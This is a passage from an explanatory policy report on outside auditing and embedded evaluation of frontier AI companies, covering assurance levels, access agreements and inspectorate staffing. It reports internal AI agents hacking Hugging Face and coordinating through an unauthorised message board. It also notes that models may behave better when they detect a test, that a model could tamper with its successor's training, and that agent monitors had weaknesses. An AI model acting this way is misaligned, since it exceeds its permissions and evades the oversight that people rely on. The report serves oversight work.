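- **Information security:** someone steals or tampers with a model, or steals users' data.
- **Social effects:** harm emerges from how people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

A model test is most useful for the first two. It can't settle the third, because a thief would attack the company's computers and staff. It may also miss the fourth, which may appear only after millions of people have used the model for months.

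Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole company by one of its parts. A safeguard may pass every test and still protect nobody if the company doesn't run it on the version its own engineers use. Auditors therefore need several kinds of access:

| Access | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model internals | Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? |
| Training process | Did training reward behaviour that the company says it discourages? |
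| Allocation of computing power | Does the company put as much into safety as it claims? |
| Governance records | Who approved a release, and what did they know? |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written procedure? |

Companies have good reasons to guard much of this, since competitors or criminals could use it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. Another suggestion is to have an AI summarise data that the auditors are not allowed to see, but the auditors would then have to check whether they can trust the summary.

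Audits of AI companies also go out of date unusually fast, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it once those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or accident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically.

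### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can support. The levels would help readers tell audits apart, since an auditor who read documents for three weeks and one who spent a year inside the company could both write "we found no serious problems".

| Level | How auditors work | What they can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
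|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information, take less on trust and consider the company as a whole | The company's claims agree with the internal evidence they checked | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
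| 3 | Make few assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | The claims hold across the company, though a careful deception is still possible | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Verify continuously, with methods that work even if the company tries to deceive them | The company is not deceiving them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company announces that its safeguards cover all internal use of its newest model. The safeguards consist of software that watches what the model does and staff who respond to its alarms. The word "all" makes this claim hard to verify, as the evidence an auditor might need at each level shows:

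| Level | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's list of internal uses, a description of the safeguards, and tests on the main system | The safeguards work on that system; the auditors have only the company's word for the rest |
| 2 | A random sample of uses from the list, access records, incident reports and interviews with engineers | Coverage is probably good among the uses on the list |
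| 3 | The auditors' own list, built from computing, billing and access records | No important use is missing, unless someone falsified those records |
| 4 | Continuous measurements from the hardware that the company cannot alter | No important use is missing, even if the company tried to hide one |

If the company lists 600 internal tools that use the model, and the safeguards miss 12 of them, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the 12. But no sample from the list will include a tool that the company left off it.

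At level 3, auditors could work like the UN inspectors in Iraq, who compared imports of growth medium with the amount hospitals could have used. If the company's chips ran the model for 100,000 hours in a month but the safeguard records cover only 96,000, someone has to explain the other 4,000, though the cause may be as simple as a faulty meter.

A company that can offer only a level 1 audit would do better to make a narrower claim, such as that its safeguards cover one named system. Funders and legislators can also use the levels, first deciding which claim they need to rely on and then how much auditing to demand.

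### Why evaluators moved inside

METR had already tried a wider assessment before the summer. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. None of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except in cases that METR marked in the report.

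OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, coordinating the attack over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

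Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI had been testing a new internal model with lowered safeguards and instructions to hack things, and had left it alone for a week. After the news came out, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests and found that similar incidents had happened there without anyone noticing. Because of a miscommunication, its supposedly closed test environment had been connected to the open internet. This is probably the best argument for outside auditors. Anthropic did not know about these accidents until it went looking, so it could not have been hiding them from evaluators.

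Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws the lesson that testing a finished model comes too late. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have prevented it. The article has three more general arguments:

1. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks arise then. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
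2. The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An outside tester can't see whether monitoring covers every internal use or how staff respond to an alarm.
3. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

Apollo Research hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it was partly arguing for its own services. The summer's accidents still support its argument, though they do not show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had many of its own employees on site and they did not prevent it. A small outside team cannot monitor every experiment, but it could have asked beforehand who would monitor this one.

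In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any agreement to slow AI development, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not competitors followed. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

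Evaluators who can ask about anything still need to decide what to ask. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that a developer state its safety claims and the evaluators try to prove or disprove them. For the risk that a model secretly works against its developers, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a company should be able to make:

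- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Demanding tests find no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about it, someone would notice.

These claims are much easier to investigate than a general promise of safety. They also depend on each other, because a record of no attempts is reassuring only if the company would have noticed one.

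### What the agreements allow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. OpenAI set the scope of each assessment together with the assessor.

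| Assessor | Length and team | Access | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing; six staff | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months; six staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Discussions with researchers, but limits on publishing what they say | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
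| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | The inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one large training run | Versions of the model saved during training, samples of its behaviour, and monitoring records | Discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests, and records of earlier tests and training | Works on site | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

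METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian-language account (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

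At OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentioned that colleagues often ignore an alarm, Apollo Research would have to find records of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but gives it some control over what may be the most useful evidence an embedded evaluator can obtain. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

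The strictest rule applies to Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, which will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about any such model. This is a drawback, because an internal model caused the summer's best-known accident. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People with some authority over the company will therefore read them.

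Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

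Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in outside evaluations. If all evaluators did this, readers could compare a six-week pilot at one company with a year's work at another. Documenting poor conditions makes them harder to hide, though it doesn't improve them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to its agreement.

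Evaluators also need to use their access well. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability may be hardest to achieve, because nobody outside the company can rerun a test on a model that only the company has.

### The first major assessment at Anthropic

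On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one faster, companies and governments will have less time to find and fix problems.

METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

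The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks:

acceleration = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

If the index had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9. That is METR's estimate, and it means that Anthropic made nearly two years of earlier progress in one year. The result depends a good deal on the method:

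| Method | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to METR, the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

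METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

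All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily tell right answers from wrong ones. METR is uncertain how far the result applies to messier real-world work. This qualification is easy to omit, as in a summary line from AP (2026) that describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

#### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

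That is a reasonable aim, since a detailed account of what makes AI research faster could speed up everyone's research. But METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't check whether that evidence supports an acceleration of 2 rather than 1.3. Being unable to examine it matters more because, METR says, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

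Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The redaction categories it announced in October are much narrower, so METR's next report should contain more evidence. It may still lack some of the same material, because one of the new categories is model architecture, which could cover much of what speeds up research.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Whatever Anthropic's reason, this shows that a company can still limit what an embedded auditor examines. A laboratory inspector, by contrast, can examine a freezer without the laboratory's agreement that it is within the scope of the visit.

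METR's assessment probably falls between levels 1 and 2 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. METR saw a lot of private data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic supplied nearly all the data and the work covered only one question.

#### What METR could add

Even so, METR found things that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

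A company's safety policy can depend on which side of a threshold it reports, even when the difference is as small as that between 1.97 and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this nearly four months after July 15, and by then METR had tested a newer model.

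In an earlier, blunter review in May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that testing the model alone would not have revealed. METR based its own conclusion partly on other tests of the model, and expected Anthropic to revise its report in response.

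The assessment is also relevant to Amodei's hope that embedded evaluators could verify an agreement to slow down. If companies agreed not to improve their models at more than 1.5 times the old rate, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would suggest a breach, but the estimate including other developers' models would not, so a company could dispute the finding in good faith. Such an agreement would need a more precise measure or a limit on something easier to count, such as computing power. But METR's assessment suggests that training compute wouldn't capture this particular acceleration.

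### Whether OpenAI's pilot keeps its promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilot and thinks the company chose four credible partners, but argues that the pilot does not deliver the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with weaker terms, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

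OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase. It offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished models, and decides which to share according to what each assessment needs. A company might reasonably start this way, because unrestricted access creates security risks and an assessor with a defined question may learn more in six weeks than one who looks through the whole company without one.

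The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access and has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. But the pilot is more than a weaker version of Anthropic's arrangement, because METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. That could reveal training problems that a broader but shallower review would miss.

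OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing an earlier version of these systems and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, Bot Mutiny reports. Checking these fixes on a follow-up visit would be routine for a laboratory inspector, and would be a good use of the new access.

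Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. If after that OpenAI still decides case by case what evaluators may see, it will be hard to keep describing the restrictions as part of a pilot.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection weakens Anthropic's comparison with banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the regulator that employs them can punish the bank. METR can publish criticism or leave, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

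Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its detailed terms, which partly address the concern about censorship but not the one about authority. METR is still some check on Anthropic, because it has publicly disagreed with the company about a safety threshold, and regulators, journalists and competitors can use that disagreement. An embedded evaluator without legal powers is most useful when another body has those powers and reads its reports.

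### The White House Accord

Outside auditing could spread beyond Anthropic and OpenAI through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Signatories pledged, in Anthropic's words, to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

On December 3 the White House set deadlines for auditing AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

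The words "auditors or evaluators" leave a great deal open. A company could invite six people to work in its offices indefinitely, or give one firm remote access to a model for ten days, and say in either case that it has partnered with an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies the accord, even though it falls short of Altman's promise. Several questions need clear answers before the deadline will mean much:

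- **Independence:** which relationships with a company would disqualify an auditor?
- **Scope:** must the audit cover internal use and information security, or only the models that customers can buy?
- **Access:** what happens if the company refuses to show the auditor something?
- **Publication:** does anyone outside the company receive the full report?
- **Consequences:** must the company fix what the auditor finds, and by when?

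The January standards may not answer these questions, because they concern companies' internal controls and not the work of auditors. But they could still give auditors the benchmark they need to assess a company. A standard that required companies to record every internal use of a model would make the claim in the earlier example much easier to check.

The short deadline favours companies that already have an evaluator. The others have four weeks to find one, negotiate access and protect their secrets, and few organisations can do the work. They will be tempted to sign a narrow contract with whoever is available. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, will presumably need a different kind of audit from a company whose main product is a model.

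The White House could considerably strengthen the accord without new legislation. It could ask each company to publish its auditor's terms in the AEF-1 format and state the auditor's assurance level. It could also ask each company to let CAISI read the unredacted report in confidence, since CAISI already handles companies' secrets when it tests their models. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. If CAISI had received the full version of METR's November assessment, at least one public body could have checked the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

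## How many staff an oversight body needs and what they cost

The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, will have few qualified people to choose from. Many people who could audit an AI company could also work on the internal safety teams that the companies have promised to form. Governments also want to hire these people, but usually pay less.

### Current staff and budgets

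The table separates money that a body has received from money that someone has requested or announced for it.

| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Received per year | Requested or announced | Organisations overseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 230 laboratories (2024) |
| HSE's laboratory inspectors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
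| AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 100 (July 2026) | £66 million | £120 million extra (October 2026) | None formally; more than 30 models tested by July 2026 |
| CAISI | Probably 80 at most (mid-2026) | Unknown | About $15 million (2026), a third of it from a loan | $27 million (2027) | None formally; signed testing agreements with three companies in May 2026 |
| EU AI Office | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026); more than 125 in the whole office (August 2026) | At least 27 specialists hired in 2024 | Unknown; €46.5 million to set up | About 40 more staff | More than 30 companies received requests (2026) |
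| METR | Unknown | Six at Anthropic (October 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | None formally; embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI |

The figure for AISI's yearly budget comes from the AI Security Institute itself, and the count of technical staff comes from DSIT (2026), then its parent department. The older total of 250 comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allotted AISI £240 million in 2025, enough for a little over three and a half years at the current rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that a further £120 million was added in October.

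CAISI's staff figure is an inference. Transformer reported in the summer that AISI had more than three times as many people, which puts CAISI at about 80 or fewer if AISI still had 250. Transformer also reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News reported about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counted the loan. The source for the EU office's total and its recruitment drive is veda.ng, a personal website that compares government AI institutes.

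The laboratory inspectorates are much older than the AI bodies, but their costs are harder to find because their staff work inside much larger agencies. In 2017 GAO recommended that the two agencies that run the select agent program draw up a joint workforce plan. Anyone planning a similar program has to estimate its cost from the workload.

### Sizing an inspectorate

Suppose a government wants to inspect 230 laboratories, the number registered in the United States in 2024, once every two years. Each inspection takes three people, and each of them spends 12 working days on preparation, the visit and the report.

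inspections per year = 230 ÷ 2 = 115

staff-days per year = 115 × 3 × 12 = 4,140

inspectors = 4,140 ÷ 180 = 23

An inspector has about 180 productive days a year. The year has about 260 weekdays, but holidays, leave and sickness take up roughly 40, and training and meetings another 40. Planning for 220 productive days would result in hiring only 19 inspectors, who would fall behind in the first year.

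The number of inspectors needed depends more on the interval between visits than on any other choice. Yearly inspections would take 46 inspectors, and inspections every three years would take about 15. The select agent program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, which would have taken 39 inspectors at 36 staff-days each, although many of those visits covered only part of a laboratory and were presumably shorter.

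A program also needs staff other than inspectors. The next table adds their work, using the American caseload for 2024 where there is one. The time per case and the last four rows before the total are assumptions, which a planner should replace with local figures.

| Work | Basis | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 115 a year, 36 staff-days each | 23.0 |
| Changes to registrations | 960 a year, one day each | 5.3 |
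| Reported losses and releases | 282 a year, two days each | 3.1 |
| Training | Four new inspectors a year, who each spend half of it learning | 2.0 |
| Supervision | One supervisor for every eight of the staff above | 4.2 |
| Legal work | Suspensions, appeals and referrals | 2.0 |
| Records and computer systems | Registrations, reports and inventories | 3.0 |
| Total | | About 43 |

So the inspectorate needs nearly twice as many people as first calculated. If each costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits, offices and travel, the total is about $10.8 million, or $47,000 per laboratory.

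Even a staff of 43 has little spare capacity for a crisis. Spending two days on each of the nearly 200 laboratories in the Dugway case would occupy more than two inspectors for a year. An inspectorate without spare staff would have to cancel routine visits to do it.

### Sizing a team for AI companies

METR has six staff at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI. If each of the six companies facing the December deadline had a team of that size, they would need 36 evaluators in total, about a third of AISI's technical staff. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit also has 36 staff, and it has to deal with more than 30 companies.

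METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 140 staff-days. At that rate, six evaluators with 180 productive days each could answer about eight questions of similar size in a year. This is probably enough to check a company's main safety claims, but not to monitor its experiments daily. After leave and training, only about four of the six would be at work on an average day.

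Evaluators need managers and administrators too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and a total cost of about $350,000 per person. On those assumptions, 36 evaluators and four support staff would cost $14 million a year, close to CAISI's 2026 funding of about $15 million.

Covering more companies quickly becomes expensive. Embedding six evaluators at each of 30 companies would take 180 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units should have at least 200 staff, which is close to that number but far more than the Commission planned. A regulator with 36 people has to choose a few companies to examine closely and rely on documents for the rest.

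### Pay, passports and vetting

A body may have money for a post and still be unable to fill it. In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Staff pay little tax, and an academic might find the offer attractive, but technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The office could do little to raise its offers because EU pay scales are rigid. As Transformer reported, it also had to hire EU citizens and was under political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant, although applications had closed in December 2024.

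Britain set up AISI to avoid many of these rules. Its technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance" that takes their pay above normal civil service rates. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, though the usual nationality rules apply to other posts. At least two people left the EU AI Office for AISI in 2025.

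Security vetting limits how much these exceptions help. According to the AI Security Institute, the two lower levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest at least ten. A researcher who moves from California can start work but may not be able to see classified material about biological weapons for two years. Not every job requires vetting, so a new body can hire sooner if it separates classified work from the rest and requires clearance only for that work.

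Pay is only one obstacle to hiring. METR sets its own salaries, well above what governments offer, and has still had difficulty filling posts. Few people have the necessary experience, and most of them got it at the companies they would be assessing. AISI's chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI, and so did CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano.

Evaluators may also leave for the companies they oversee, since someone who has learned how to find dangerous abilities in a model is valuable to the company that built it. Suppose evaluators stay two years on average and each replacement takes six months to hire. A fifth of the posts would be empty at any time, so a body that needs 36 people at work should create 45 posts. Cutting the hiring time to two months would reduce that to 39, and would cost less than matching the companies' salaries.

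CAISI has lost its leaders for other reasons. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. Losing three senior people would be a considerable loss for a centre of this size, even if they kept working on the same subject.

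Legislators can make hiring harder without meaning to. The House bill that would give CAISI a legal basis limits how many "critical technical experts" it may hire. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed in committee to remove the cap but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

### Computing power and secure rooms

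Most tests of a finished model need relatively little computing power, because the testers don't have to train it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models securely. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its models in 2024.

Security is the expensive part, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and whoever holds that copy becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation's proposal therefore includes a facility cut off from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by states. The Federation estimates that setting up the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million. The chips can account for only a small part of this, since 512 of them at an illustrative $40,000 each would cost about $20 million.

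A tester can avoid that expense by working on the company's own computers, as embedded evaluators do. The company then keeps its weights, but it also controls the equipment that runs the test. This is acceptable for most tests. It is less satisfactory for those whose results would matter most to a government, such as whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, because the test questions are secret and the government would not want to share them with the company.

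AISI has the advantage of priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Federation suggests that CAISI could borrow classified computers from the Department of Energy as a stopgap. Secure facilities take years to build, so a government has to commit the money before it knows how badly it will need them.

### What CAISI would need

The two detailed estimates of what CAISI should cost are both far above what it receives.

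| Figure | Per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million | Received |
| The same with the year's share of the loan | About $15 million | Received |
| House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Approved in committee in June 2026 |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Estimate |
| President's budget for 2027 | $27 million | Requested |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | Estimate |
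| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67 million to $155 million, plus setup | Estimate |

The bill would only authorise the spending. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law, and could appropriate less. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient". According to Transformer, House rules on new spending kept the bill's supporters from proposing more.

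The Institute for Progress started from the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives to CAISI, and estimated the staff for each. It used a salary of $195,200, which is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. This gives $52 million for four areas of work:

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
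| Running tests and following AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing experts into government | $3.5 million |

Support staff, further overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. Computing is only 8% of the cost of personnel and overheads, or somewhat under $6 million. The limited version would run basic tests but drop many secondary tasks.

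The Federation of American Scientists published its estimate in 2025, before the alarm over Mythos. It is for a larger body with 80 to 150 technical staff, a secure computing centre and the authority to warn the president directly about emergencies. The Institute's $52 million would pay for about 150 people at $350,000 each, so the two estimates roughly agree on staffing and differ mainly over the building.

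Both organisations want a stronger CAISI, and their estimates depend on how much they ask it to do. A body that only developed and ran tests would need the first two items in the second table, which make up nearly three quarters of the $52 million. Adding the same share of the other costs brings the total to about $62 million, still four times what CAISI had in 2026. The administration's request of $27 million would pay for little more than the limited version, and it predates the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. In November, ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

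### Appropriations, fees, levies and gifts

A steady budget can matter as much as a large one, because specialists rarely leave a good job for a post that may disappear in a year. Legislatures can provide steady funding but often don't. A third of CAISI's money for 2026 came from a loan that covered only 2025 and 2026. Early in 2026, Congress had to restore NIST's funding after a proposed cut, according to veda.ng. AISI's £240 million came from a multi-year settlement, which makes it easier to offer people a career. The Federation recommends a similar multi-year appropriation for CAISI, with its own line in the budget and a GAO review after three years.

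Agencies can also move money around. According to the Institute for Progress, NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of the about $1.1 billion in its main research account. Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI or lend it staff. These measures could sustain a team through a year when its budget falls short, but each depends on an official who may later want the money or the people back.

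Fees move the cost of a service from taxpayers to the organisations that use it. HSE charges employers by the hour when its inspectors find a serious breach of the law. This income falls when employers comply with the law, so it can't be an inspectorate's main source of funding. A fixed fee for registration or for each test provides more predictable income.

A levy spreads the whole cost across an industry, regardless of what inspectors find. American banks fund one of their main federal supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, this way, so it needs no annual appropriation. Split evenly among six AI companies, the full $84 million for CAISI would come to $14 million each. If one company left, the others' bills would rise by a fifth or the budget would fall $14 million short. A legislature would also have to make the levy compulsory by law, so that no company could use its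 contribution as leverage.

METR depends on donations. Philanthropy got independent AI evaluation started years before most governments were interested, and a donor can approve a grant in weeks. But donors change their priorities, and a grant usually lasts only a few years. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which donors and companies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. The Institute for Progress sees the foundation as a supplement for things like fellowships, while appropriations would still pay for the core work. That division seems right, because donors can risk money on projects that may fail, but a body with legal duties has to meet its payroll every year.

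### Signs that a body is too small

An overworked oversight body rarely announces that it has stopped doing part of its job. The easiest sign to measure is a growing backlog. If an inspectorate can carry out 115 inspections a year and 130 fall due each year, it will be 60 behind after four years, or about six months' work. Managers can hide a backlog by lengthening the interval between visits, so outsiders should ask when inspectors last visited each site.

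Overseers who are short of time also replace visits with desk reviews, in which they read documents the organisation sends them. This is reasonable for a laboratory with a good record, but not for one that nobody has visited in years, so the share of inspections done on site is worth publishing.

AI evaluators may rely on the company's own tests, as METR largely did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A larger team could have repeated at least the tests on which the conclusion depended. Reusing a company's results saves effort and isn't necessarily a mistake, but the evaluators' report should state which results they checked.

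The Institute for Progress says some questions go unanswered because no one has the resources to investigate them, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

### What automation can replace

Software can do much of the reading and repetitive work. Once someone has written a set of test questions, running it on another model takes few people. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that other testers don't have to build their own. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to need most of its engineers early, while it builds its tests, and to move them to other work later. The Institute thinks the tests could run for many years before they need major updates. This looks optimistic, because many tests have become too easy for AI models within a year or two.

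Interpreting a model's test results takes longer than producing them. An evaluator may have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was flawed. Another AI can do the first reading, but a person should check a sample of what it passed as well as what it flagged. If that AI is closely related to the model being tested, both may make the same mistakes.

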